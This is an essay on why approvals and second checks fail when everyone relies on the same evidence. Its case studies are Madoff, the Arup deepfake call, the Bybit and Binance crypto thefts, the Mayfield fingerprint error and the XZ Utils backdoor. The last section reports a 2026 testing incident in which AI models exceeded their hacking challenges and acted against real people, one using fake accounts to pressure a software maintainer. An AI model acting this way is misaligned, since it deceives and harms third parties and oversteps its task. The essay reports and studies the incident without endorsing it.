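Friehling's audit reports went to the SEC each year as well as to investors, so both had an accountant's word that the firm was sound. The complaints behind the 2004 and 2005 examinations had questioned whether the auditor was independent, but neither examination team looked into it. An investor who knew about both the audit and the SEC's examinations would have counted two favourable reports on Madoff, but neither rested on outside evidence that the securities existed.

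### Those who were not convinced

Kotz found that many private firms did basic checks and decided not to invest, although they could not force Madoff to disclose anything. Some did not believe that such a common strategy could produce his returns. Others could not see how he was trading so many options when there was no sign of anyone on the other side.

The e-mails from Renaissance show how a firm could check whether Madoff's reported trades were plausible. Its risk manager looked up the volume of index options traded on the exchange around the dates in Madoff's statements. On generous assumptions, including that Madoff had made every trade in the options he used, that volume could have supported a fund of about $750 million, or $2.1 billion if he spread his trades over three days. People estimated his fund at $5 billion to $15 billion.

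It also seemed unlikely that he traded privately with dealers. None of the dealers Renaissance had asked reported seeing significant volume, and whoever took the other side of the trades would apparently have had to accept losing prices. The risk manager concluded that "none of it seems to add up."

Renaissance had Madoff's statements, as the feeder funds did, but it tested them against exchange data and dealers' accounts, which Madoff did not control. It also knew enough about trading to judge what was possible. Its analysis therefore didn't depend on his word, though its decision to keep half the money invested relied partly on other people's judgment.

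Harry Markopolos, a securities executive and fraud investigator, testified that it took him "about five minutes" to see that Madoff was a fraud, according to WBUR's *Madoff Tipster Harry Markopolos Assails SEC* (2009). He sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last listed about 30 warning signs, including implausibly consistent returns and a seemingly impossible volume of options trading. Anyone could test these points against public market figures without trusting Madoff, the auditor or Markopolos.

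Markopolos's repeated warnings were less independent of each other than they may seem. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an e-mail that became an exhibit to the inspector general's report, Markopolos (2009) explained that he had submitted the case to the SEC's Boston office three times and that Boston had sent it to New York each time. In 2005 the New York staff were sceptical almost at once and turned down his offers of more evidence.

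It is hard to tell from these examples how often outside analysis would have worked. Sceptics are easy to find after a fraud has collapsed, and Kotz did not say how many firms did similar research and invested anyway. Deciding not to invest is also easier than proving fraud. An investor can avoid or leave a fund because its strategy makes no sense, and some of the Renaissance staff suspected improper trading more than invented trades.

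Firms that avoided Madoff without reporting their doubts protected only themselves. The SEC learned of Renaissance's doubts because an examiner happened to read the firm's e-mails during an inspection. The e-mails contained an excellent analysis, but when the examiner asked about them, Renaissance played them down. It replied that the writers had overreacted, and that it had reduced its stake because of the rate of return and the size of the holding.

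### Incompetence or dependence?

Perhaps the SEC's staff were bad at their jobs, and better examiners would have caught Madoff whatever anyone else did. Much of the inspector general's evidence supports this. The examination teams were inexperienced and had no specialist in verifying investment returns. They planned poorly and worked without supervision for much of their time at Madoff's firm. The Washington examination stopped when managers moved its staff to another project, and never resumed. Two days before the enforcement staff questioned Madoff in 2006, an NASD official told them they needed to do more homework first, but they went ahead anyway.

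The private firms' success also supports this reading. Kotz found that the firms had relied on the same warning signs that the SEC considered and dismissed. SEC staff had good evidence from outside Madoff's firm, including the complaints, and misjudged it. Kotz found no evidence that financial ties to Madoff or interference by senior officials had influenced their work.

Better training for the examiners would not have made Madoff's own records true. The SEC's staff caught him in several contradictions and then usually asked him to explain them. A cleverer examiner might have pressed him harder, but knowing to ask someone else mattered most. One senior SEC examiner told the inspector general that independent third-party verification was the "only way to verify" the trading of someone suspected of running a Ponzi scheme.

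Deference to Madoff may also have played a part. At the hearing where Kotz testified, Senator Richard Shelby said that SEC staff had shown Madoff more deference than they showed the people who reported him (Senate Banking Committee, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Failure*, hearing transcript, 2010).

The Washington and New York teams also failed in much the same way. Both looked for front-running, lacked the same expertise and relied on Madoff for the facts. Neither office knew of the other's examination until Madoff told one of the teams, so it is very unlikely that the similarity came from one team adopting the other's judgment.

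The SEC's failure to catch the fraud is better explained by incompetence than by dependence on others, but the mistake did so much damage because investors relied on its examinations. If they had ignored the examinations, the SEC's failure would have left them no worse off than if it had never looked. The inspector general was investigating the SEC, so his evidence is much stronger on its incompetence than on investors' reliance. He established that the examinations reassured investors, but he did not measure how many would otherwise have checked further or stayed away.

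The SEC Office of Inspector General made 37 recommendations, many about training, planning and staffing, and the SEC's examination office agreed to all of them. One would require examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever an examination involved specific allegations of fraud. An examiner can follow that rule without being especially suspicious or knowing much about options, but someone still has to read the outside parties' replies.

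## Bybit and Arup, where approvers were shown a false picture

Madoff's investors could compare his statements only with other documents from his own firm. In early 2024, fraudsters faked a whole meeting to deceive an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. They invited him to a confidential video call, where he saw what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. All were deepfakes, realistic fake images and voices made with AI. The employee was suspicious at first, but he put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

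### A faked meeting at Arup

Seeing a colleague's face used to be good evidence that a message was genuine, because a fraudster who had broken into an executive's e-mail could imitate the executive in writing but usually not on camera. At Arup, however, the fraudsters sent the meeting link and controlled what the employee saw and heard there, so the call gave him no evidence independent of their first message. The familiar faces all came from the same source, though he may have taken them as several separate confirmations.

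The employee sent the money in 15 transfers, so he had 15 chances to reconsider. But if he relied on the same call each time, the later transfers got no new scrutiny. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office, a channel the fraudsters did not control. The company's inquiries began about a week after the fraudsters first contacted him.

Arup confirmed the use of fake voices and images, and told Prakash that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. It is not publicly known which other payment controls the firm had or whether a second person had to approve the transfers. Yuman Chau, an auditor writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, noted that nobody had determined whether staff followed the usual procedures. Chau was surprised that one person could move so much money without oversight, and recommended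 that at least two or three senior executives approve large transfers.

How much that would have helped depends on what the executives looked at. The real chief financial officer would have known at once that the instructions were false. A second manager in Hong Kong might well have been fooled too, either by joining the same call or by relying on the employee's judgment of it.

### How multi-signature approval works

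Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, required several people to approve payments from its main reserves. On 21 February 2025, thieves still took about $1.5 billion from the exchange.

Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it by using the key to sign transactions digitally. If a wallet has only one key, one thief or dishonest employee can empty it. A multi-signature wallet is a program on the blockchain, the shared public record of transactions, that releases money only when a set number of people have signed the same transaction with their own keys. Bybit's wallet needed signatures from three of its six authorised signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025).

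Bybit's staff managed these approvals through Safe{Wallet}, a website provided by an outside company called Safe. One signer would propose a transaction there and sign it. The others would see it there, check it and add their signatures. Once a transaction had three signatures, anyone could send it to the network to be carried out.

Requiring three of the six signatures is a strong defence against dishonest signers. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If one signature were enough, the chance that somebody could steal the money would be about 5.9%. Since three are needed, at least three signers would have to be dishonest, and the chance of that is only about 0.002%. The wallet protects against stolen keys in the same way, because a thief who has one key still needs two more.

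### What Bybit's signers saw

The thieves got three valid signatures without stealing a key or recruiting a signer. Earlier that month, they had tricked a developer at Safe into giving them access to his computer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. From there they reached the cloud account that held Safe's website files, then altered the site. They worked during the developer's normal hours, which helped them avoid notice.

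Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired to investigate, found that the altered code affected only two wallets. One was Bybit's, and the other probably belonged to the attackers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe's other customers could use the site as usual, so they had no reason to complain. The attackers appear to have installed the code two days before the theft, and they replaced it with a clean version two minutes after the false transaction went through.

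Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which holds reserves offline, to a warm wallet, which they used for day-to-day needs. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, was the last to sign. He said all the signers had seen the correct destination and web address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. But when a signer approved the transfer, the altered site sent a different transaction for signing.

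*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes from the altered code that the site then put the original details back, so the next signer would also have seen an ordinary transfer. The transaction the three had actually signed gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who emptied it within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes.

Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that Bybit's staff had used to start or sign the transaction. Three honest people at different computers had all relied on the same false display. Even a careful check would have found that the displayed amount and destination matched the planned transfer. The conditional miss rate for anyone who relied on the website was therefore 100%, so the second and third approvals added no protection against this deception.

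As with any shared cause, requiring more signatures could not have lowered this part of the risk. If there is a 1% chance that someone alters the website and every signer believes it, requiring all six signatures instead of three leaves that chance at 1%, because the three extra signers would be deceived too.

### The signing devices

The altered website could not hide all the evidence from the signers. They signed on hardware devices, which hold a person's key. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* recounts Zhou's statement that the data looked correct on the website but had changed by the time it reached the device. The device therefore received the transaction that the signer was really approving.

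The transaction would have been difficult to read. Some devices display the main details of such a transaction, while others ask the user to sign without showing them. Rivas and colleagues did not know exactly what Bybit's signers had seen on their devices, but they compared the real and false transactions on some common wallets. The two looked slightly different, and most of the important information was in a form that people cannot easily understand. One field showed that the false transaction was a different type from Bybit's usual transfers, but this was not conclusive because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

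The researchers concluded that the signers had trusted the website and signed without carefully checking the contents. If so, the signers failed together partly because they all relied on the same website, and partly because each would have had to interpret the same obscure data to discover that it was wrong.

Bybit (2025) announced that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers", and that outside investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the team behind Safe's website agreed that the attackers had used a developer's machine to propose a "disguised malicious transaction". It added that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or in the programs that control its wallets.

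These accounts are compatible, but neither company explained why the check on the signing devices had failed. Changpeng Zhao, a former chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, publicly asked how the attackers had got past several signers' devices and whether the signers had failed to verify the transaction properly. The Safe team urged its users to be vigilant when signing and promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify.

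The deception was good enough that it would be unfair to blame only the signers. Rivas and colleagues thought Bybit had chosen a wallet with more functions than it needed. A simpler one that allowed only ordinary transfers could have shown signers readable details and would not have permitted the operation the attackers used. They also suggested an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. Bybit usually sent money from this wallet to another of its own, so such a service could have rejected the false transaction even if nobody noticed anything odd on a screen. But it would have needed to read the transaction people were actually signing rather than the details on Safe's website.

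The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and calls the hacking activity behind it TraderTraitor.

### Binance, where the attackers went around the approvals

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026. It first suspected that the attackers had used one engineer's laptop, but its initial report five days later described a longer campaign involving several employees' computers (Binance, 2026). The FBI again blamed North Korea, which denied it.

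In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team, whom the company calls Engineer A, downloaded a tampered copy of a common software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who worked with him.

In September, someone posing as a project director approached another employee, Engineer B, on a job-hunting site. A fake recruiter interviewed him by video and shared a social media account full of personal photographs to win his trust. In a second interview, a supposed chief executive told him to download a test assignment. He downloaded it on his work computer, and his security tools did not detect the malware it contained.

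On 20 October the attackers used his computer to get into an internal AI tool, which they then used to take over the machines of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's machine they found a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged on to C's computer, used A's credential and ran a program that started the theft, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

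The program gave them access to the service that signs payments from Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Donnelly explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) that exchanges let these wallets pay out without a person approving each payment. One of the wallets had made about 18.9 million payments, far too many for people to inspect one by one.

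Binance disclosed that the attackers made their transfers "outside the normal withdrawal process". In its account of that evening, Binance does not mention any employee approving a transfer, or explain whether large withdrawals normally need human approval or what limits the signing service applied. The company is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them. It is also reviewing which transactions its signing rules cover, which suggests that the rules may have had gaps.

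On this evidence, the Binance theft was mainly a case of stolen access rather than shared judgment. The false recruiters deceived Engineer B, but they did not ask him to approve a payment. There is also no sign that a group of approvers saw a false display, as Bybit's signers did. Adding approvers to the normal withdrawal process would not have stopped attackers who went around it. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the theft was "not a single mistake or a single breach", according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026).

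The way the computers signed still resembles Bybit. The hot wallet used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of the information needed to sign, so nobody can steal a complete key from any one of them. Binance found no evidence that a key had leaked. The attackers did not need one, because they could get the signing service to produce valid signatures for their own transactions. Dividing the key protected it from theft but did not establish whether a requested payment was legitimate.

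The divided key also slowed the response. The transfers began at 20:05 UTC, and an internal alert about their size prompted Binance to investigate. By about 20:20 the attackers had used the signing service to give their own program continuing authority over Binance's largest Ethereum wallet, and four minutes later they moved about $2.5 billion out of it in one transaction. Suspending withdrawals did not cancel that authority. Because no single key could revoke it, Binance's engineers had to devise a special procedure, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

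### When another approver helps

Adding approvers helps against a dishonest or careless colleague, but not against false evidence that all of them rely on. Extra signers could still have helped Bybit if they had also looked at their devices. Suppose each signer had a 10% chance of noticing the false transaction on the device and raising the alarm. If those chances were independent, three signers would have caught it 27% of the time and six 47% of the time. The real benefit would probably have been smaller, because the data were hard for everyone to read. If all six had relied only on the website, they would have had no chance of catching it.

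At Arup, a second approver might have made much more difference, because detecting the fraud did not require reading obscure data. One phone call to the real chief financial officer, on a number the fraudsters had not supplied, would probably have exposed it.

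## The Mayfield fingerprint, confirmed by examiners who knew the first answer

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, after matching his fingerprint to one from a terrorist attack in Spain. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all said the print was his, but it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. This case involved no fakery, unlike those at Arup and Bybit, where thieves faked what the approvers saw. The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

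On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one print and used them to search databases covering more than 47 million people.

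A search of this kind produces a list of the closest candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. Mayfield's left index finger came fourth on a list of 20. His prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager on a charge that the authorities later dropped. Green decided that the finger matched and, as was normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates.

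FBI rules normally required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew that Green had declared a match. He confirmed it on 19 March, and Wieners reviewed their results and agreed.

At least two other colleagues looked at the prints informally, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Both noticed differences as well as similarities but said they had too little time to study the prints properly. One was concerned about the upper left part of the print, which did not fit Mayfield's finger, and thought he might have mentioned this to Green in passing. Neither was the official verifier, and their doubts did not change the identification.

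On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone a court can detain to secure their testimony, and he spent two weeks in custody.

Spanish police found Daoud through other evidence. In April, suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up in a flat near Madrid, where police found documents with his name on them. They already had Daoud's fingerprints because of an immigration offence. His right middle finger matched the print from the bag, including the upper left part, and his thumb matched another print on the same bag. The head of the Spanish laboratory had three teams and an outside expert confirm the result before telling the FBI on 19 May. Five days later the FBI withdrew its identification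 and apologised to Mayfield.

### Ten shared features and five imaginary ones

Examiners compare prints mainly by looking at where the ridges end or split. Green listed 15 such features that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's finger. Ten of them were real features of the print, and FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. By coincidence, the two men's fingers had as many as ten features in roughly the same positions, with the same numbers of ridges between them. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no report of prints from different people sharing more than eight or nine features in this way.

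The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. There is no evidence that Green had noticed any of them before he saw Mayfield's prints, and the inspector general's experts found little or no support for them in the blurred print alone. They concluded that Green had started to see details in the blur because Mayfield's clear print suggested them.

This also happened with the features Green marked for the database search. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his mind about the type or position of five of the seven, and each change made the match look better. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that he had been right the first time about four of those five.

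The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, though it appeared in one of Mayfield's army fingerprints but not in another taken from the same finger on the same day. The examiners explained the upper left part of the print by supposing that it came from a separate touch, but the evidence for this was mixed at best.

The database search had made a mistake of this kind more likely. A search through millions of people finds the true source if that person is on file, but it also finds the innocent people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. Examiners therefore face much harder comparisons than they would with suspects found in other ways. Kenneth Smith, a member of the panel that reviewed the error for the FBI, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He had come across 25 to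 30 of them, and all but one involved candidates from a computer search.

### The dispute over the second check

The FBI's panel had seven fingerprint experts, most of them from other police forces and agencies. It concluded that the examinations by Massey and Wieners were "tainted" because both examiners knew Green's answer. One member worried that an ordinary examiner might not feel comfortable disagreeing with a supervisor.

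The inspector general did not find enough evidence to conclude that the verification procedure contributed to the error. Massey did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's conclusion influence him. He also waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies, which suggests he took some care. But Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, so his reasoning remains unknown.

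Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. He had not done a full examination of his own. The inspector general gave this little weight because the rules did not require Wieners to check the match and he was not the formal verifier. That is fair as far as the rules go, but anyone who heard that three FBI examiners agreed would have counted Wieners as one of them, when by his own account he had relied largely on the judgment of the other two.

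Wieners also said that since becoming unit chief in 2001, he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The inspector general suggested that examiners may have been cautious because they knew a colleague would check their work, or that the second check may not have been screening out much.

Later research makes the second explanation more likely. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a test in which 72 examiners each rejudged 25 pairs of prints they had first judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications. Across all types of decision, most changes were to inconclusive.

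If examiners fail to repeat one in nine of their own identifications, they should sometimes disagree with a colleague's. Casework may be much easier than the test, but even if independent verifiers declined to confirm only one identification in 200, they would decline about ten in 2,000.

Wieners may never have heard about some verifiers' refusals. Before the reforms, if a verifier declined, a supervisor could pick another without recording it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). That might explain why he had no disputes to settle, but it would make the second check look even weaker, because an identification could stand even after a verifier had declined to confirm it.

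### What the outside expert knew

The inspector general's best argument was that Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, had made the same mistake. Moses had worked for the San Francisco police and had no FBI colleagues to offend. If he could match the print to Mayfield without workplace pressure, that pressure was not needed to explain Massey's mistake either.

This argument holds for pressure, but Moses could still have been influenced by the FBI's answer. The court had asked him to review a match for which Mayfield was already in jail, and Mayfield's lawyers had chosen him from three names that the FBI laboratory recommended. In a later talk about his error, Moses said that after he found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He seems to have known the FBI's answer while he was working. If so, his check was primed, like Massey's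 and many second checks in hospitals, and it cannot show what an examiner would have decided without knowing the answer.

Moses did have his own reason for agreeing. He had never seen or read about prints from two people that shared eight features, and many American laboratories treated eight as enough for an identification. He told the court that the comparison was "quite difficult", but he reported 16 shared features. Since the two men's fingers shared only about ten, he too may have seen similarities that were not there.

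Other evidence also suggests that the print was hard for all the examiners. Green made the first mistake with no earlier answer to influence him. When the FBI received Daoud's prints, its examiners still could not agree. Some thought the print was Mayfield's, some thought it was Daoud's, and others thought it might be two overlapping prints, one from each man. Four examiners with 93 years' experience between them worked through the night and declared the print useless for identification. A few weeks later, three FBI examiners identified it as Daoud's. But the laboratory already had a mistake to defend by the time of the overnight review, so the confusion may not have been entirely due to the print.

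The Spanish police rejected the FBI's match even though they knew about it. They found seven features that seemed to fit Mayfield, but also differences they could not explain. So knowing the first answer did not make agreement inevitable, at least for examiners in another organisation.

Most likely, the error began because the prints looked so alike, and later examiners' reliance on earlier judgments helped it survive. The close resemblance misled Green and would have made the comparison hard for anybody. Wieners then largely accepted his colleagues' judgment. It is impossible to tell how much Massey and Moses were swayed by the resemblance and how much by knowing the FBI's conclusion. A blind check could have separated the two influences, but nobody did one before the arrest.

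The inspector general's experts said that an examiner could have identified Daoud from the digital image that the FBI first blamed for the error. The shared evidence was therefore probably not the problem.

### What a blind second examiner catches

How much protection a blind check gives depends on how often examiners who work separately make the same mistakes.

The first large study of this question came out in 2011, five years after an FBI committee had recommended one. It was a "black box" study, which the National Institute of Justice describes as measuring the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. Ulery and colleagues, from the non-profit Noblis and the FBI, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. They chose pairs comparable to the results of searching a database of more than 58 million people.

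Five examiners made six false identifications in the study, a false positive rate of 0.1%. About 23 examiners received each pair on average, and no two of them made the same false identification, so a blind second check by any of the other participants would have caught every one. This is strong evidence that most false identifications are not shared. But six errors is a small sample, and the pool may not have included any two fingers as alike as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

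Examiners were much more likely to miss a true match. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once. Blind second checks would have caught most of these errors but not all, because more than one examiner got some of the same pairs wrong, as the formula for shared difficulty would predict. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attributed differences between examiners' conclusions partly to the images and partly to the examiners, who set their own decision thresholds. A second examiner with a different threshold may therefore catch an error.

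Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) published the most recent successor to the 2011 study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They assigned 100 pairs to each of 156 examiners, using candidates from searches of the FBI's current system, which replaced the one that found Mayfield. The false positive rate was about 0.3%. Again, no two examiners made the same false identification, but some made the same wrong exclusions.

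Both studies tested examiners who did not know anyone else's answer, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary verification, in which the second examiner knows the first one's answer.

### Experiments on bias

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested what happens when examiners know an earlier answer. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier, but told them it was the Mayfield pair, which the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation. Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

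The 2012 study found that examiners sometimes change their minds even without such a story. But if each examiner had an 11% chance of doing so, at least four out of five would change their minds less than once in a thousand such experiments. The story almost certainly influenced them. However, it was an extreme story, because it told them they were looking at a notorious error, and five examiners are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

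Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) studied bias in the verification stage, with more reassuring results. Experts given biasing information reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than those given none. Novices were more easily led to a wrong answer. Knowing the first result may therefore make some experts more careful, though it is less awkward to be cautious in an experiment than to refuse to confirm a colleague's match.

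### How the FBI changed its checks

After the Mayfield error, reviewers at the FBI laboratory proposed one blind verification per report. The second examiner would receive decoy prints along with the real ones, and up to 10% of the packages would contain no match. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thought examiners would be able to recognize the blind verifications and might take less care over the others. It recommended planting non-matches in a small share of all verifications.

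The laboratory tried making decoys but found it difficult and time-consuming, according to the inspector general's 2011 follow-up review. Instead, it introduced blind verification for cases like Mayfield's, in which an examiner reaches a conclusion about only one print. The rule covers exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications, so that a blind verifier cannot assume the first examiner found a match. A supervisor chooses the verifier from a different team and supplies an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the inspector general they could not guess the first answer.

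In most verifications, the second examiner still knew the first one's conclusion and which finger to look at. The laboratory used blind checks where it thought the risk of error was highest.

Hiding the first answer does not stop an examiner from being misled by the suspect's print, as Green was. The laboratory therefore also made examiners mark the features of the unknown print before looking at a known one. They must use a second photograph to record anything they notice later. A reviewer can then see which features the examiner found only after seeing the suspect's print.

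The inspector general worried in 2006 that a verifier who disagreed might be "talked into" agreement. The laboratory still asks examiners to discuss their disagreements, but now requires the disagreements to be recorded. If the discussion ends in an identification, another examiner must verify it blind.

The laboratory also had examiners blindly recheck 174 identifications from old cases, each of which rested on a single print from a database search, and they confirmed all of them. This is reassuring, but if one in a hundred such identifications were wrong, a sample of 174 would still contain no errors about 17% of the time.

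Perhaps the best sign of improvement was that verifiers had begun to disagree with examiners. Every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few such cases. They said that disagreements were still infrequent, but that nobody assumed any longer that a verifier would agree.

### The European Union's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation using AI for remote biometric identification may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. The main example is recognising faces in camera footage.

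The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

Requiring the two people to verify separately helps, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Green and Massey might well have satisfied this rule, since both were qualified and each examined the prints himself.

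Even two examiners who never confer would start with a candidate that the system chose for its resemblance, so a close enough lookalike could fool them both.

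## XZ Utils, where many systems relied on one maintainer's trust

Unlike the examiners in the Mayfield case, who looked at the fingerprint themselves, most people who run open-source software have never looked at its code, although anyone may read it. They rely on its maintainer, who decides which proposed changes to accept, publishes new releases and chooses who else may do these things. Large projects have many maintainers, but a small one may have a single volunteer, even if thousands of other programs use it.

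XZ Utils, one of these small projects, consists of tools for compressing data and a library that other programs use. Almost every version of Linux includes it. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for more than a decade, mostly alone and unpaid. Distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which assemble thousands of programs into complete operating systems, packaged his releases, and companies installed those packages on their servers. The distributors and companies were in effect relying on Collin's judgment about whom to trust.

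### How a contributor became a maintainer

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list, and kept sending useful work. The following spring, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow. One said there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". He added that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

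By early 2023 Tan could add changes directly and publish releases. In February 2024 Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a hidden backdoor, and followed it with 5.6.1 in March. The remote login program on some Linux systems loads XZ's library, and on those systems the backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands without logging in.

Collin's decision to trust Tan was reasonable given what he knew. Tan had done real work for the project, and Collin badly needed help. The complaints seemed to come from several different users. But the accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and people who later studied the messages suspected that Tan, or a group behind that name, had written them all. If so, Collin was in much the same position as the Arup employee, who saw several familiar faces that all came from one source.

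### The checks that started from Collin's decision

Code review offered little protection once Tan had direct access, because nobody else had to approve Tan's changes. Most of the malicious code was in files that Tan presented as test data, which a reader could not easily interpret. The part that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who read the whole repository would not have seen it. Release packages often contain extra files, so the difference did not look suspicious. Rebuilding the package from the public code and comparing the results, an approach called reproducible builds, could have exposed the extra code without anyone needing to trust Tan.

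Tan also signed the releases. A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a file and that nobody has altered it since. This protects users against an outsider who breaks into a download site, but Tan was a maintainer, and distributors accepted Tan's key because Collin had given Tan that role. Once Collin had misjudged Tan, the signature check was certain to pass, so its conditional miss rate for this backdoor was 100%.

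The distributors' packagers mainly checked that a new release could be built and worked with the rest of the system. They had thousands of programs to package and could not read all the code in each one. Tan spent weeks urging Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, to adopt the new release, and another account asked Debian to do the same. The development versions of Debian, Fedora and openSUSE all included it. Their approvals were not independent, because all three relied on Collin's judgment of Tan.

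Testing came closer to catching the backdoor. The project's own tests mostly checked that XZ compressed files correctly, and it did. Google also ran a service that fed malformed data to open-source programs to find bugs. In 2023 Tan got Google to turn off a feature of XZ during those tests, and the backdoor later used that feature. The request may have made no difference, but Google had little reason to question a maintainer's advice on testing their own program.

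A tool that looks for memory errors then reported problems in version 5.6.0. Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer, later said that he and his colleagues had worked with Tan to fix them, without knowing that the backdoor was the cause. The tool had found real evidence without relying on trust in anybody, but the people who saw it asked Tan about it, much as SEC staff had asked Madoff to explain his contradictions.

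### Why Freund's discovery was independent

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the database's speed on a development version of Debian. He noticed that remote login attempts were using a surprising amount of processing power, even when they failed immediately because the username was wrong. An attempt that used to take about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He also remembered seeing odd memory errors a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ's library and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. Distributors withdrew the affected versions before they reached the stable releases that most servers run.

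Freund wrote that he at first suspected Debian's package, not XZ itself. So he began with the same trust in the project as everyone else, but his evidence did not depend on that trust. The delay would have occurred whatever Collin thought of Tan and however many people had approved the release. Freund looked for the cause by examining the software instead of asking its maintainer to explain.

His discovery also took a lot of luck. He was not a security researcher, and he was testing something else. He happened to be using a development version, and the backdoor was slow enough for him to notice. A more efficient one might have reached the stable releases through the same chain of approvals.

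### An AI model presses a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model used fake accounts to put similar pressure on a maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, models went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

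The conditions made such behaviour easier. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, but AISI found that this did not fully explain the misbehaviour, since a model sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed.

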